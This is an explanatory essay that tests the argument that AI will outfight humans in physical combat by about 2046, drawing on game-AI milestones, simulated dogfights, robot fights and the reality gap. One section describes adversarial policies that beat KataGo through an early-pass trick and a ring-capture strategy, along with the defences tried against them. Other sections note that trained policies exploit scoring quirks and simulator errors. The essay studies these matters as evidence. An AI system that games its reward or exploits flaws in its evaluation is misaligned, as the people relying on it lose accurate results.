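# Does the pace of AI progress support expecting AI to outfight humans within twenty years?

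## The claim and what would make it true

Artificial intelligence (AI) programs have beaten the best human players at chess, Go and several video games, and in August 2020 one beat a US Air Force pilot in a simulated dogfight, a close-range fight between two aircraft. If programs needed about twenty years to get from weak play at Go to winning simulated air combat, they might need another twenty to get from simulated fights to real ones. "Physical combat" here means fighting between bodies or machines in the real world, so a win in a simulation is at most evidence about it.

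Written out, the argument has four premises.

1. Since about 2006, AI has quickly mastered hard games and simulated fights.
2. Skill that an AI system gains in simulation carries over to real machines.
3. Combat needs nothing beyond the skills so acquired.
4. The pace of progress will last.

The claim is that AI will outperform humans in physical combat by about 2046. For this to be true, AI would have to beat skilled human opponents reliably, not just once, under stated conditions.

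The date looks shaky even before anyone examines the premises. Someone who made this argument just after the simulated dogfight of 2020 would have arrived at 2040, and six years later the same premises give 2046. They do not fix a date because a steady pace gives an arrival time only when the distance is known, and none of them measures how far a real fight is from a simulated one. The argument assumes that this distance is about the same as the one AI has already covered in games. That assumption belongs with the premise that the pace will last, where it is easy to miss.

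How long AI takes to match human skill also depends on the starting point. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, has timed how long programs took to climb through the range of human ability. Its *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) gives about 21 years from beginner to high professional level at that video game, which fits a twenty-year timeline. But AI Impacts also gives more than 30 years for Go and around 50 for chess, both from beginner to superhuman play. Go fits that timeline only if we start counting at least ten years after programs reached beginner level.

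### Relatives of the argument in print

Published pieces tend to use one or two of these premises without completing the argument. James Stavridis, a retired US admiral, comes closest to completing it. In a newspaper column, he went from AI's defeat of the Go master Ke Jie in 2017 to asking whether fighter pilots would soon be obsolete. But he saw a big leap from a laboratory simulation to a $50 million jet in a dogfight, and he thought the necessary engineering was years away.

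Mark Esper, then US defence secretary, sounded more confident in September 2020. As Coffee or Die reported, he took the simulated result to show that algorithms can outperform humans in virtual dogfights, and he announced a contest between full-scale aircraft for 2024. That would be a step from simulation to physical combat, but he set a date only for holding the contest, not for an AI victory. *AI's Inhuman Advantage* (War on the Rocks, 2023) went further, concluding from the victories of AI agents that machines can far outperform humans in command and control. Running a battle is a much bigger job than aiming a gun, so the inference needs a strong version of the premise that combat demands no skills beyond those already shown.

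An article by Sam White in War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College, shares the argument's premise about pace but little else. White started from the futurist Ray Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns", the idea that technology advances exponentially faster over time, and described the battlefields of 2035 to 2050. War Room's 2018 index dates the article to 27 November, well before the simulated dogfight. White did not argue from games or predict that machines would outfight soldiers. He expected advantages in physical domains to be "brief and few", and the lasting advantage to go to whoever knows, predicts and decides better.

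OODA Loop quotes Elon Musk telling an Air Force audience in February 2020 that "the fighter jet era has passed". His remark is even further from the claim that AI will outfight humans, because he was talking about drones replacing jets, and a person on the ground can fly a drone.

### How a program learns to fight

Four terms from machine learning come up constantly in the evidence. The simplest is the simulator, a program that computes what would happen in a fight, including where each aircraft goes, what forces act on it, and whether a shot hits. Thousands of simulated fights can run at once, faster than real time, and a crash doesn't destroy a real aircraft.

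A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its next action from what it senses. In modern systems it is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with very many adjustable settings. For a dogfighting program, the inputs might be the positions and speeds of both aircraft, and the outputs might be movements of the stick and throttle. Researchers often write a policy as π(a | s), the probability of taking action a in situation s.

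Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The policy fights a bout in the simulator, which returns a score, such as +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The training procedure then adjusts the network's settings slightly, so that actions that tended to come before good scores become more likely in similar situations. After enough bouts, the average score rises. The designers have to choose how bouts are scored, but they don't have to specify what a good turn looks like. The policy will learn whatever behaviour raises its score, even if that behaviour isn't sensible.

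An AI learning to fight also needs an opponent. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as agents interacting with copies or past versions of themselves. *Competing for pixels* (2024) explains the advantage of this method, which is that the opponent always matches the learner's skill, even as the learner improves. In practice, the two sides often take turns learning, with one side's policy frozen while the other adapts to it.

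A well-known weakness of self-play is that a policy can become very good at beating one opponent and lose the ability to beat older ones. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this problem for drones that chase other drones. OpenAI faced the same problem when it trained a system for the video game Dota 2. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the system played 80% of its games against its latest version and 20% against past ones, because an agent that only has to defeat its immediate predecessor can win with a narrow set of strategies.

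Learning to fight by trial and error takes an enormous number of bouts, and real aircraft and robots break, so most of the learning has to happen in a simulator. Nearly everything else in the argument therefore depends on simulated skill carrying over to real machines. Engineers use the term "reality gap" for the performance a policy loses when it moves from simulation to a real machine. A policy that has fought only versions of itself may also do badly against a person who fights in an unfamiliar way, so a fair test should let the human opponents study the machine and change their approach between bouts.

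### Who chooses the actions

A machine is autonomous if it chooses its own actions during the contest, with no human steering. It is teleoperated if a human steers it from a distance, even if software keeps it balanced. This distinction matters when interpreting the robot fights of 2026.

On 18 September 2026 Frankie LaPenna, an influencer, put on protective equipment and fought a six-foot humanoid robot in a cage in San Francisco. REK, a company that stages robot fights, organised the bout. LaPenna landed several punches, and one of the robot's kicks sent him across the cage. TechSpot's *Humanoid robots pummel YouTuber in cage matches* (2026) reports that he fought three different robots. T3's *When UFC and Robot Wars collide* made clear that human operators were controlling the machines and that the robot was making no decisions of its own. A person had therefore beaten LaPenna by using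 a robot, though anyone who saw only the clips could reasonably think that the forecast had come true twenty years early.

Software still controlled part of the robot's movement. Łysoń (2026), in *Roboty okładają się pięściami i ostrzami na ringu. Ludzie tylko trzymali kontroler*, compared a later REK event to a fighting game, in which the player presses the kick button and never thinks about how the character will stay up on one leg. A real humanoid has to be kept upright, which the person holding the controller cannot do with a button. So a bout of this kind is decent evidence about motors and balance, but not about whether a machine can read an opponent and pick the moment to strike, which the argument needs. The bout would also fail the test because LaPenna was not a professional fighter.

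Guided missiles pose the opposite problem. If they count as AI outperforming humans in combat, the conclusion came true decades ago, for reasons unrelated to self-play. Missiles have long outperformed any human thrower, and a homing missile steers itself after launch. The Economist's *Fighter aircraft will soon get AI pilots* credits guided missiles with ending the classic gun duel in the air and places the last recorded duel near the end of the Iran-Iraq war.

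Military policy already draws this line according to who selects the target. The US Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A system meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected, such as a "fire and forget" homing munition, is semi-autonomous. The directive does not cover munitions that an operator guides by hand. A system still counts as autonomous if the operator can step in and call off an attack. That seems right for a test as well, provided that a bout the operator has to stop counts as a loss for the machine.

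### Four kinds of combat and a test for each

"Physical combat" covers at least four activities: air combat, unarmed fights, small-unit ground combat and war as a whole. A machine could be very good at one and bad at another, so the table proposes a test for each. "Within visual range" means close enough for the pilots to see each other.

| Kind of combat | Human opponents | Bouts and pass mark | Rules | Autonomy |
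|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air combat | Ten serving fighter pilots, in the cockpit | 20 fights within visual range and 20 beyond it; at least 15 wins in each set | Real aircraft of one type, simulated shots, one acceleration limit for both sides | No human input once the fight begins, except to stop it |
| Unarmed fights | Ten professional fighters of the robot's weight | 20 fights; at least 15 wins | Rules of an established combat sport, with padding on the robot | The same |
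| Small-unit ground combat | Ten trained infantry squads | 20 exercises; at least 15 wins | Unfamiliar real terrain, simulated weapons, equal budgets | Machines receive a mission, then choose routes and targets themselves |
| War as a whole | A human-commanded force with comparable resources | No repeatable series; victory in an actual war | The law of war | AI selects targets and plans the campaign |

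The pass mark is a judgement call, and someone else might prefer 14 or 18. It is set at 15 because a machine exactly as good as its opponents would win 15 or more out of 20 bouts only about 2% of the time, if each bout is an independent coin flip. Five straight wins would be nearly as unlikely by luck, with a chance of 1 in 32. But five wins against the same person would mostly reflect that person's ability, so the test uses ten opponents.

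The requirement that pilots sit in the cockpit comes from a real case. Chinese researchers claimed that AI had won a dogfight between real aircraft, but Futurism reported that both aircraft were small and uncrewed, and that the human flew one of them by remote control from the ground. That pilot could not feel the aircraft move. The result may well be an engineering achievement, but it is little evidence of how AI would perform against a trained pilot in a fighter.

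Whether to limit acceleration is harder to decide. Fortune (2020) reported that both aircraft in the 2020 simulation pulled 9 g in their turns, or nine times the force of gravity, which people do not tolerate for long. A speaker in Mind Matters' *#6 AI Smash Hit 2020!* (2021) pointed out that AI fighters do not have this weakness. An aircraft designed without a pilot could turn harder and might win with mediocre tactics. The reason for the win would not matter to an air force, but it matters to the argument, because the premises concern skill that programs have learned, and a tougher airframe is not a learned skill. The table therefore sets the same limit for both sides. A second series without the limit would test whether AI wins when it can use its physical advantage, provided the two results are kept separate.

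Weight raises the same difficulty in the cage. Combat sports sort fighters by weight because heavier fighters have an advantage, and a robot much heavier than its opponent could walk him into the fence without any fighting skill. Matching weight and padding the robot's metal body would make the bouts a better test of fighting ability. Regulators may not allow twenty such bouts, though. California told REK to stop its human-against-robot fights, according to TechSpot. The forecast about unarmed fights could therefore stay unsettled for legal reasons long after the engineering is good enough.

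Close-range air combat is the most favourable case for the argument in this exercise. DARPA (2019), the US defence research agency that ran the simulated trials, considered dogfights a good test case because they have a clear objective, a measurable outcome and physical limits set by the aircraft. The same features make a game learnable. But an article in the Royal Aeronautical Society's *Artificial Intelligence and air combat* treats skilled dogfighting as a tool for shaping the outcome of a far more confusing fight. The table therefore includes a second set of fights beyond visual range, where radar, missiles and guesswork about the enemy matter more than tight turns.

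Ground combat has much less structure for an AI to learn from. The Pentagon's directive calls for weapons that work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", and infantry squads who may devise new tricks between exercises would be such adversaries. Putting a robot near a front line is a far weaker achievement than beating them. tportal's *Ne umaraju se i ne osjećaju strah* describes the Phantom MK-1, a humanoid robot built to handle human weapons, two of which went to Ukraine in February 2026, at first for reconnaissance. Its maker says it will act only with human approval, which would disqualify it under the table's rules.

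The test works poorly for war as a whole, and it is hard to see how to improve it, because nobody can rerun a war twenty times with the sides swapped. War also involves several contests. A RAND report, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, identifies four: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. AI could help both the side that hides and the side that seeks. Both armies will also have AI, so the table's matchup of machines alone against humans in command may never take place.

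Forecasts about AI in war usually concern whether armies will adopt it, rather than whether it will outfight humans. David Petraeus, a former CIA director, expects AI staff officers to coordinate autonomous systems by 2030, according to Mondo's *Jezivo upozorenje bivšeg šefa CIA*. That could happen even if AI is no better at war than the officers it works beside, since armies also buy machines to save on operators.

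## How quickly AI mastered games

The argument's first premise, that AI has quickly mastered hard games since about 2006, is mostly true. Programs reached world-class play in one game after another, and the later games took less time than the earlier ones. But several wins came under special rules, and the best public Go program had a weakness that an amateur could exploit.

Around 2006, Go programs adopted Monte Carlo tree search. This method plays out many possible continuations from the current position, partly at random, and favours the moves that most often lead to wins. By 2012 the program Zen could use it to beat the professional Masaki Takemiya with a head start of four stones, roughly what a strong amateur would need. AlphaGo, built by Google DeepMind, combined tree search with neural networks and beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016.

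The table gives dates for Go and six other games. The dates are approximate, because people can disagree about when an attempt becomes serious and what counts as strong amateur play.

| Game | Serious attempt to strong amateur | Strong amateur to top players | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 2006 to about 2012 | About 2012 to 2016 | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 (2016) and Ke Jie 3–0 (2017); AlphaZero beat AlphaGo Zero, a successor of AlphaGo, 60–40 (2017) |
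| Atari games | 2013 to 2015 | No contest with top players | DQN reached over 75% of a games tester's score on 29 of 49 games (2015); Agent57 passed the human benchmark on all 57 (2020) |
| Poker (no-limit Texas hold'em) | Mid-2000s to an unclear date | Unclear date to 2017 | Libratus beat four professionals over 120,000 two-player hands (2017); Pluribus beat professionals over 10,000 six-player hands (2019) |
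| Dota 2 | 2017 to mid-2018 | Mid-2018 to April 2019 | OpenAI Five beat the world champions, OG, 2–0 (2019) |
| StarCraft II | 2017 to 2018 | 2018 to 2019 | AlphaStar beat two professionals 5–0 each (2018), lost a live game (2019), then ranked above 99.8% of players (2019) |
| Stratego | No clear dates | Expert level in 2022 | DeepNash placed third on the online platform Gravon (2022) |
| Gran Turismo | 2020 to 2021 | Within 2021 | GT Sophy's team lost 70–86 to top human drivers in July 2021 and won 104–52 in October |

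Every game in the table with clear dates took AI less than twenty years to master. Go took about ten, and the recent video games took around two. These times make AI progress look faster than it was, because they are counted from when a well-funded team with suitable methods took up the game. AI Impacts counted 21 years for StarCraft, while the table gives two, because people had been writing StarCraft programs long before DeepMind worked on the sequel. For a forecast about combat, the longer count seems the better guide unless someone can show that the right methods already exist.

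The table also mixes different levels of success. The Atari programs were compared with the recorded scores of a professional game tester, not champions. In Stratego, a board game in which players hide the identity of their pieces, *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) claims human-expert level for DeepNash, which is less than beating the best. Zhang and colleagues add that it won nearly every match against existing Stratego programs. The poker programs beat top professionals, but the margins look small because luck decides so many single hands. Libratus won about 15 big blinds per 100 hands and Pluribus about 5, a big blind being the larger of the two forced bets made before players see their cards.

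Mastering a game also takes much less computing power than it used to. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent trained for seven days on four graphics processors (GPUs) to play an online strategy game in which players can see only part of the map. The agent beat the two strongest humans 189–67 and 32–18, and it came first in all ten weekly rankings while it played on the public ladder. Its win rates of 74 and 64 per cent are below the 75 per cent pass mark proposed above for physical combat, but over this many games they are unlikely to be due to luck.

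### Why games were fast to learn

Go has nearly everything that this kind of training needs. KataGo, the strongest public Go program, learns by self-play, so it always has an equal opponent. The rules of Go are exact, so the computer can work out the board after every move without error. At the end it counts the points to determine the winner, without a human judge. The training procedure then adjusts the neural network to better predict who will win from a given position and to better suggest the moves that a long search would have picked. The board then resets instantly for the next game.

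Exact rules matter most for the comparison with combat. The Go board is the same in training and in a match, so a move that works in one works in the other. Free restarts matter because the program loses constantly while it learns. According to KataGo's project page, volunteers' computers have generated more than 106 million training games since November 2020. One copy of the program lost each of those games, and none of the losses left anything to repair.

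An automatic score can still be hard to learn from. A game of Dota 2, in which two teams of five fight over a map, lasts about 45 minutes and involves some 20,000 decisions. A single win or loss at the end does not show which decisions helped. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* therefore also rewarded events along the way, such as collecting resources. People who knew the game chose those rewards at the start of the project and changed them little afterwards. Straka and colleagues succeeded in Generals.io by rewarding only the final result.

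OpenAI's Dota system, OpenAI Five, also needed a lot of practice. OpenAI (2019) reported that it played about 45,000 years of games against itself over 10 calendar months, at an average of 250 years per day. That average covers only the 180 days on which training ran. According to the later paper, the other days were lost because the team sometimes restarted training or went back to an earlier version.

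OpenAI Five practiced for the equivalent of 45,000 years, or more than 500 million games at 45 minutes each. Someone who played eight hours a day for twenty years would get less than seven years of practice. OpenAI Five thus needed far more practice than a person does, and it finished in ten months only because so many games ran at once. Each game ran at about half normal speed because the computers could then run slightly more than twice as many. A thousand real machines fighting day and night in real time would need 45 years to get the same amount of practice.

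OpenAI's Dota 2 system kept improving with more practice. The version that lost to professionals in August 2018 at The International, the game's main tournament, had trained on the equivalent of about 10,000 years of play. The 2019 version won 99.9% of its games against that one. OpenAI had expected to need new ideas about planning, but found that it mainly needed more scale. Once the engineers knew what worked, they trained a second system from scratch in two months, using about a fifth of the computation, and it beat the champion version more than 98% of the time. Much of the original ten months had therefore gone into building the method and keeping up with changes to the game. A team starting on combat would also have to build its method first, so it would face the longer kind of schedule.

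### How fair the video game matches were

After AlphaStar's first wins, DeepMind pointed out that the system gave fewer commands per minute on average than its professional opponents. Critics replied that the average was misleading because, in battles, AlphaStar made short bursts of more than a thousand precise actions a minute, far more than a person can usefully make. AlphaStar also received information about every visible unit on the map at once, while a human has to move a camera to see them all.

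In January 2019, a version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera lost a live game to Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the two professionals AlphaStar had beaten 5–0. That version had trained for less time, so the loss doesn't prove that the earlier wins depended on the wider view. DeepMind then kept the camera restriction and limited the system to 22 actions in any five seconds. Under those rules, it ranked above 99.8% of players on the game's official ladder. This seems like a fair demonstration of great skill, though repeated wins over the world's best players would show more.

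OpenAI Five had a different advantage in that it played a restricted version of Dota 2. The full game then had 117 heroes, the characters that players choose from, each with its own abilities, but OpenAI Five's matches used only 17. The matches also left out items that let one player control several units at a time, and the system's heroes bought items according to fixed scripts written by people. In the LessWrong thread *OpenAI releases functional Dota 5v5 bot*, a strong amateur player objected that the restrictions in 2018 seemed to remove much of the long-term planning, but still found the result more surprising than AI beating humans at Go.

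The restriction on heroes partly reflected how slowly the system learned new ones. After The International, OpenAI spent several weeks training it with up to 25 heroes. With the new heroes, the system reached about the 95th percentile of human players and was still improving, but too slowly to be ready for the match against OG. OpenAI thought the problem was solvable and offered several possible explanations for the slow progress, but didn't test them. It then retired the system as a competitor, so nobody found out how long the system would have taken to learn the full game.

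Reaction speed is a weaker objection to OpenAI Five's results than to AlphaStar's. OpenAI Five reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, against roughly 250 for a typical person responding to something they see. But it received the state of the game as a list of about 16,000 values, so it never had to recognise an enemy in an image. OpenAI chose this because it wanted to study strategy and because rendering every training game as images would have taken far too much computing power. A machine in a physical fight has to work out this information from its cameras and other sensors.

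To look for weaknesses, OpenAI let the public play against the system for four days in April 2019. It won 99.4% of 7,257 games, and 29 teams beat it at least once. OpenAI counted 3,140 abandoned games as wins, but the system also won about 99% of the others. The test's short length is a bigger limitation, because Go players had used KataGo for about three years before researchers published a reliable way to beat it.

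### The weakness in KataGo

Ten years after AlphaGo, the best human Go player still needs a handicap against AI. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world number one, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that he chose this handicap because he thought humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game". He lost the first game and won the other two. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that he had studied KataGo for months, and that even afterwards he would not claim that he could beat it consistently with two stones. The Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 reported in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) that KataGo had only 20 seconds per move and had to stop calculating while Shin thought.

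Yet an amateur had already beaten KataGo after giving it a nine-stone head start, using a strategy that a computer had found. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. KataGo stayed fixed during this training, so the adversary could keep probing the same opponent. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

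The first adversary mostly exploited a technicality by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the rules used for computer Go. The researchers blocked the trick with a simple rule about passing and trained another adversary, which found a more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The new adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group and then slowly surrounded it. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the ring was captured, often only one move before.

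This adversary is bad at Go, and human amateurs beat it. Yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals, so a rating on a single scale cannot describe how these players compare. People can also learn the adversary's trick. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author of the study, studied its games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online, without a computer's help. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Tseng, 2023) describes him as an amateur. His nine-stone win came against an earlier version of KataGo than the one Shin played, so the two results don't measure the same program. They do show that a program's strength against normal play is a poor guide to its strength against someone who has found a weakness.

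KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of training games from ring positions. This stopped the original adversary, but it started winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others. One put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence, and the other replaced its type of neural network with a transformer, the design behind most language models. *Beyond the Board*, a summary from the research group FAR.AI, gives a figure for the December 2023 network.

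In the table, "visits" are the positions KataGo examines before each move. Tseng and colleagues estimate that 64 visits are enough for superhuman play. Each row uses an adversary that the researchers trained or adapted for that version.

| Version of KataGo or a relative | Defence | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 network | None | 97% at 4,096 visits; 72% at 10 million |
| May 2023 network | Some training from ring positions | 47% at 4,096 visits; 17.5% at 100,000 |
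| December 2023 network | More such training | 65% at 4,096 visits; 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 network | The same, with positions from newer attacks | 56% at 65,536 visits |
| Research version | Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% at 65,536 visits |
| Research version | Transformer network | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The defences made attacks harder, and longer searches usually helped KataGo. A newly trained adversary won 81% of games against the nine-round version at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Still, no defence made KataGo safe, and one adversary learned a trick that did not involve rings. Changing the network design did not help, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, in which a program never faces an opponent that plays differently from itself.

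It is unclear whether KataGo still has the ring weakness in late 2026. Its main training run switched to transformer networks in August, and its developers describe them as stronger and more efficient, but their update log doesn't mention the weakness. The published attacks predate these networks, and the earlier transformer result is a reason not to assume that the switch fixed the problem. Someone would have to train a new adversary to find out.

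This matters more for combat than the disputes about video games do. An enemy has a strong reason to look for such a weakness, and may have time to study a captured machine. The weakness should also have been easier to fix in Go than in most settings, because the rules never change and each move offers a limited set of options.

### Unfamiliar games

Before facing people, every program in the first table practised only one game or used a separate network for each game. Soldiers and other fighters often have to work out new situations on the spot, so it is also useful to know how well AI plays games it has never seen. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests this with small puzzle games that come without instructions. The player has to discover the controls, rules and goal by playing.

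*VISTA* (2026) explains that players earn full credit for finishing a level in as many actions as the human baseline, partial credit for taking more, and none for leaving the level unfinished. Later levels count for more toward the score. The baseline, drawn from about 500 members of the public, is the median number of actions among those who completed the level. OpenAI estimates from the gameplay logs that the average human tester would score 48%.

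When the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and passes the model's actions back to the game. The two differ mainly in what the model can remember.

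OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a problem with the official harness at that time, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and kept only a record of its moves and some short notes. When that record became too long, the harness deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra are consistent with this result. Astra's 99.9% came from ARC Prize's Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the private reasoning and compresses long conversations.

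The Standard harness is the better measure of progress over time because it treats all companies' models alike. Even on that harness, scores rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in about six months. The other harness is probably closer to what Astra can do in practice, since people also get to remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Comparing scores across the two harnesses is a mistake. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW did this in its launch coverage, which set Astra's 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness.

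The very low scores in March also exaggerated how bad models were at working out rules. *DiG-bench* (2026) closely recreated the logic of five ARC-AGI-3 games in short texts, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model available around the time of the launch, cleared every level. The copies were not exact, but the result suggests that much of the difficulty lay in seeing and spatial reasoning. Some of the later rise may therefore come from better handling of grids and longer memory rather than better discovery of rules.

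Even so, the ARC-AGI-3 results rebut one objection to the first premise. In 2019 it was reasonable to object that AI masters a game only after thousands of years of practice at it. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, so it can now get started in a strange environment without much trial and error. That doesn't make it a faster learner than a person overall, because its earlier training used an enormous amount of text and other material, none of which counts as an action. The games also have fixed rules and are turn-based, so the model can think for as long as it needs, and no opponent is searching for its blind spots, as the adversary did with KataGo.

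### Which games became famous

Researchers do not pick games at random, and the public hears mostly about the ones that AI wins. People remember the Dota 2 match against OG, but Dota 2 with all 117 heroes could be listed as an unfinished attempt. A table of famous victories therefore makes progress look faster and more even than a table of every attempt would.

Researchers deliberately set AI some hard targets. OpenAI took up Dota 2 because the game felt out of reach for existing methods. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the first ARC benchmark was built to resist the memorisation that had helped AI reach superhuman results in games such as Go. That benchmark remained a useful test from 2019 to 2024, but its interactive successor lasted a much shorter time. If AI had progressed quickly mainly because researchers avoided hard targets, these tests should have lasted longer.

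The famous games can all be run using little computing power, scored automatically and restarted at will. The OpenAI Five paper proposes that the same methods can solve any continuous contest between two teams in which one side's gain is the other's loss, if hundreds of thousands of copies can run in parallel simulation. Dogfights come close to meeting that condition because engineers can calculate how an aircraft flies. Two people grappling on the ground, or a squad clearing an unfamiliar building, are much harder to simulate well enough for the practice to be useful.

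## Why skill learned in simulation may fail on real machines

Some good evidence supports the argument's second premise, that skill gained in simulation carries over to real machines. Drones that learned to race in simulation have beaten human champions, and AI pilots have flown a full-sized fighter aircraft. But a policy usually performs somewhat worse on a real machine than in simulation. The size of this reality gap depends on how well the simulator matches the situations the machine will face, and in a fight the opponent partly determines those situations.

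### Where the errors come in

Suppose a humanoid robot has learned to box in a simulator. Many times a second, its policy reads the robot's sensors and sends each joint a target position. The motors move the joints, the feet push against the floor, and the fist lands or misses. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) surveyed how simulated and real robots differ in *The Reality Gap in Robotics* and found differences at each of these steps.

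Many simulators add random noise of a fixed size to each sensor reading. Real noise varies with temperature, lighting and the robot's movement, and errors in successive readings tend to be related. A boxing robot might therefore misjudge its opponent's distance for several readings in a row, whereas in simulation the errors would mostly have cancelled out.

Most simulators also treat a motor as if it delivered the requested torque, or turning force, immediately. A real motor takes time to respond, its gears have some slack, and protective electronics limit the current. Battery voltage falls when the motors draw a lot of power, so the robot has less torque available when it throws a hard punch. Designers rarely model the battery, because its behaviour depends on its age, temperature and recent use.

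Contact with the floor is even harder to simulate. Real materials deform and friction changes with speed, so a foot can stick, slip or lift off within a single step. To save computing time, simulators use simpler models, such as a spring that pushes back harder as the foot sinks slightly into the simulated floor. Fey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found in *Contact-UAN* that raising their simulated humanoid by 2 mm roughly halved the force on its feet. An error too small to notice by eye can therefore change how hard the robot pushes off.

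Even a simulator that matched a new robot perfectly would become less accurate as the robot's joints loosened and its motors heated up. It would also need a realistic human opponent. Simulated people typically follow set patterns of movement with a few basic reactions, according to Aljalbout and colleagues, so they behave very differently from a person trying to win.

Reinforcement learning keeps whatever raises the score, so a policy trained in simulation comes to rely on the simulator's errors that work in its favour. If the simulated motors are too strong, for example, the policy may learn a jump that the real robot can't perform. This reliance makes the errors less likely to cancel out, even if some make the simulated fight too easy and others make it too hard.

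### How much a small error can cost

Kearns and Singh (2002) proved a result called the simulation lemma in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. If a model is close enough to the real world at every step, a policy will earn nearly the same total reward in both. Their version leaves out the exact constants in this bound, which Lobel and Parr (2024) provide in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*.

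Suppose the policy can earn between 0 and 1 point at each step. Later points count for less, by a factor γ (the discount) for each step of waiting. With γ = 0.99, a point that is a hundred steps away counts for about 0.37, and the greatest possible total is 1/(1 − γ), or 100 points. Let r be the simulator's largest error in the points it awards at any step. Let ε be the largest gap, at any step, between the simulated and the real probability of some outcome. Then

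|V(real) − V(sim)| ≤ r/(1 − γ) + γε/(1 − γ)²

where V(real) and V(sim) are the totals that the same policy can expect in reality and in the simulator. Lobel and Parr measure the error in probabilities by adding up all the differences, which gives twice ε, so their formula has an extra 2 in the last denominator.

The bound contains a square because each step has a chance ε of going wrong, about a hundred steps matter, and one mistake can lose all the points still to come, up to about 100. If the simulator awards points correctly, r is zero. With ε at 0.001, or one chance in a thousand per step, the bound is then 0.99 × 0.001 / 0.0001 = 9.9 points, about a tenth of the greatest possible total. With ε at 0.01, the bound is 99 points, which is useless because a policy can't lose more than about 100 anyway. The humanoid in Fey and colleagues' experiments acts 50 times a second, so a hundred steps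 would last two seconds.

The formula overstates the possible harm from larger errors because it counts some losses more than once. Lobel and Parr corrected this and derived the tightest possible bound, which is about 9 points for an ε of 0.001 and about 50 for an ε of 0.01. But these figures apply to one fixed policy. A policy trained to score well in the simulator can fall short of the best real policy by up to twice as much, because its simulated score may be too high and the better policy's too low. With an ε of 0.01, that is again nearly the full 100 points.

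All of this describes the worst case. Lobel and Parr show that their bound is exact for a simple world with two states, a good one that gives a point at every step and a bad one that gives nothing. In one version of this world the policy stays in the good state forever, while in the other each step has a small chance of dropping it permanently into the bad state. Most movement isn't like this, because a robot that leans too far can sense the lean and correct it with its next action.

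*ASAP* (Gao, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much this feedback helps. The researchers worked with the Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid about 1.35 metres tall. When they recorded commands in one simulator and replayed them in another, with the robot unable to react, it drifted 20 mm off course in a quarter of a second and 81 mm in a full second. They also tested policies that could react. On movements of medium difficulty, the robot strayed an average of 111 mm from the human movement it was copying in the simulator where it had trained, and 114 mm in a different one. So feedback made up for nearly all of the difference between the two simulators. It helped less in a third, where the error on easy movements rose from 98 to 140 mm, though the robot still completed them.

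Fighting is probably closer to the worst case than walking is. A boxer can recover from a missed punch, but a knockout is very much like Lobel and Parr's bad state.

### Ways of narrowing the gap

The most direct remedy is to measure the real machine and put the results into the simulator, which is called system identification. Engineers might weigh each part, time the motors' responses and check how long signals take to arrive. Gao and colleagues tried a version of this by searching for the masses, balance point and motor settings that best reproduced recorded movements. In the replay test, this reduced the drift after one second only from 81 mm to 78 mm. Measurement can correct only the quantities a simulator already includes, so a more accurate weight for the robot won't make up for leaving out slack in the gears.

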